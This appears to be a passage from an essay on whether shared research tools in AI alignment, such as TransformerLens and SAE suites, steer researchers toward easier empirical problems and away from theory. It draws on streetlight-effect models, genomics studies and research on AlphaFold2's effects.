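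Pure mathematicians have all of these things and agree much more on what counts as a result, yet Kenna and Berche found that research groups in the field gain little from growing beyond about four people. Mathematicians can still use theorems from anywhere in the world, so theorists may benefit a great deal from a common literature even if they gain little from a large team.

Sharing partial results could even do harm. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) models scientists deciding whether to leave their other projects for a big new problem. In the model, sharing partial solutions affects who chooses to work on the problem, and it can delay the full solution if it deters important contributors. This is a theoretical possibility, not a finding about alignment. Nobody seems to have measured whether textbooks, problem lists or checked proofs have made alignment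 theorists more productive. ELK gave many people a common question, but that does not show they answered it any faster.

### Whether tools draw people towards easy problems

If empirical researchers keep getting better tools and theorists don't, the difference may affect what newcomers choose to study. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares most of the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. In one of his examples, Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob spends the same months on an easier topic, gets some results, and receives more funding. When this happens across a field, most people end up working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter. Wentworth also thinks many newcomers turn away from a hard problem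 as soon as they see no way to start.

Shared tools would strengthen this effect by helping Bob produce results sooner. But Wentworth assumes, without offering data, that most researchers are under the streetlight. One later reviewer objected that much of what he describes is sensible prioritisation by tractability, and that he was wrong about the technical backgrounds of people in a major training programme. Wentworth also acknowledges that his selection model would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones.

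Other fields offer better evidence that tools influence what people study. In *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade*, Isserlin, Bader and colleagues (2011) looked at 48 human proteins called nuclear receptors. Scientists discovered about 30 of them around the same time in the 1990s, without knowing what the proteins did. By 2009, good chemical tools existed for all 19 of the most-cited receptors but only two of the other 29. Citations tended to rise when a tool came out. Companies had tried to make tools for the whole family, so popularity probably doesn't fully explain which receptors got them, but Isserlin and colleagues accept that they cannot separate cause from correlation.

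*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows how even sensible people can search too narrowly. Suppose five researchers face five projects, each with a 50% chance of being worth 0, a 30% chance of being worth 5 and a 20% chance of being worth 10. They choose once, see the results, and choose again. With no other information, they try different projects, which earns them 3.5 each on average. They then all move to the best one, worth 8.2 on average, for a total of 11.7 each.

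Now suppose everybody knows from the start that one project is worth 5. A researcher who tries a different one loses 1.5 on average in the first round and gains only 1 in the second, so all five stay with the known project and earn 10 each. This is the same free-rider problem that arises with tools, but here it applies to discoveries.

In a laboratory experiment with a similar game, revealing a middling project lowered the group's earnings by 5% and its chance of finding the best outcome by 56%. Revealing a poor project made no significant difference, and revealing an excellent one helped. Hoelzemann and colleagues then studied genetic research on 3,864 diseases. Diseases with a promising but not outstanding gene discovered before 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to have a major breakthrough later than diseases whose early candidates had all been poor. Human genes with counterparts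 in mice are cheaper to study, and a second analysis that used this difference supported the same conclusion.

A tool that covers the whole field does not necessarily have this effect. AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, gave biologists predicted structures for a vast number of proteins that nobody had studied closely. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that basic research on proteins without a known structure then rose by 15–40% relative to proteins that already had one. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) looked only at laboratory experiments that determine structures. Among proteins that AlphaFold2 predicted well along their whole length, follow-up structures rose by 64%, but first structures of unsolved proteins did not rise. AlphaFold2 seems to have broadened the research that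 uses structures while narrowing the experiments that determine them.

TransformerLens may narrow research less than a suite of SAEs does, because it works with thousands of models and the suite covers only a few. Neither helps much with the question of what alignment should mean. Even so, the mouse study suggested that cheaper tools need not narrow a field.

Empirical research may also have grown for reasons unrelated to tools. One commenter on Nguyen and Barnett's post pointed out that incremental work looks more attractive as AI improves, because the problems of current systems become more like the ones people worried about all along. To separate this from the effect of tools, somebody could track individual researchers before and after a release such as Gemma Scope. If more theory researchers moved to SAEs soon after a release than in months without one, that would support the claim that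 tools lead people away from harder questions. If the new SAE researchers mostly came from outside alignment, theory would have lost few researchers.
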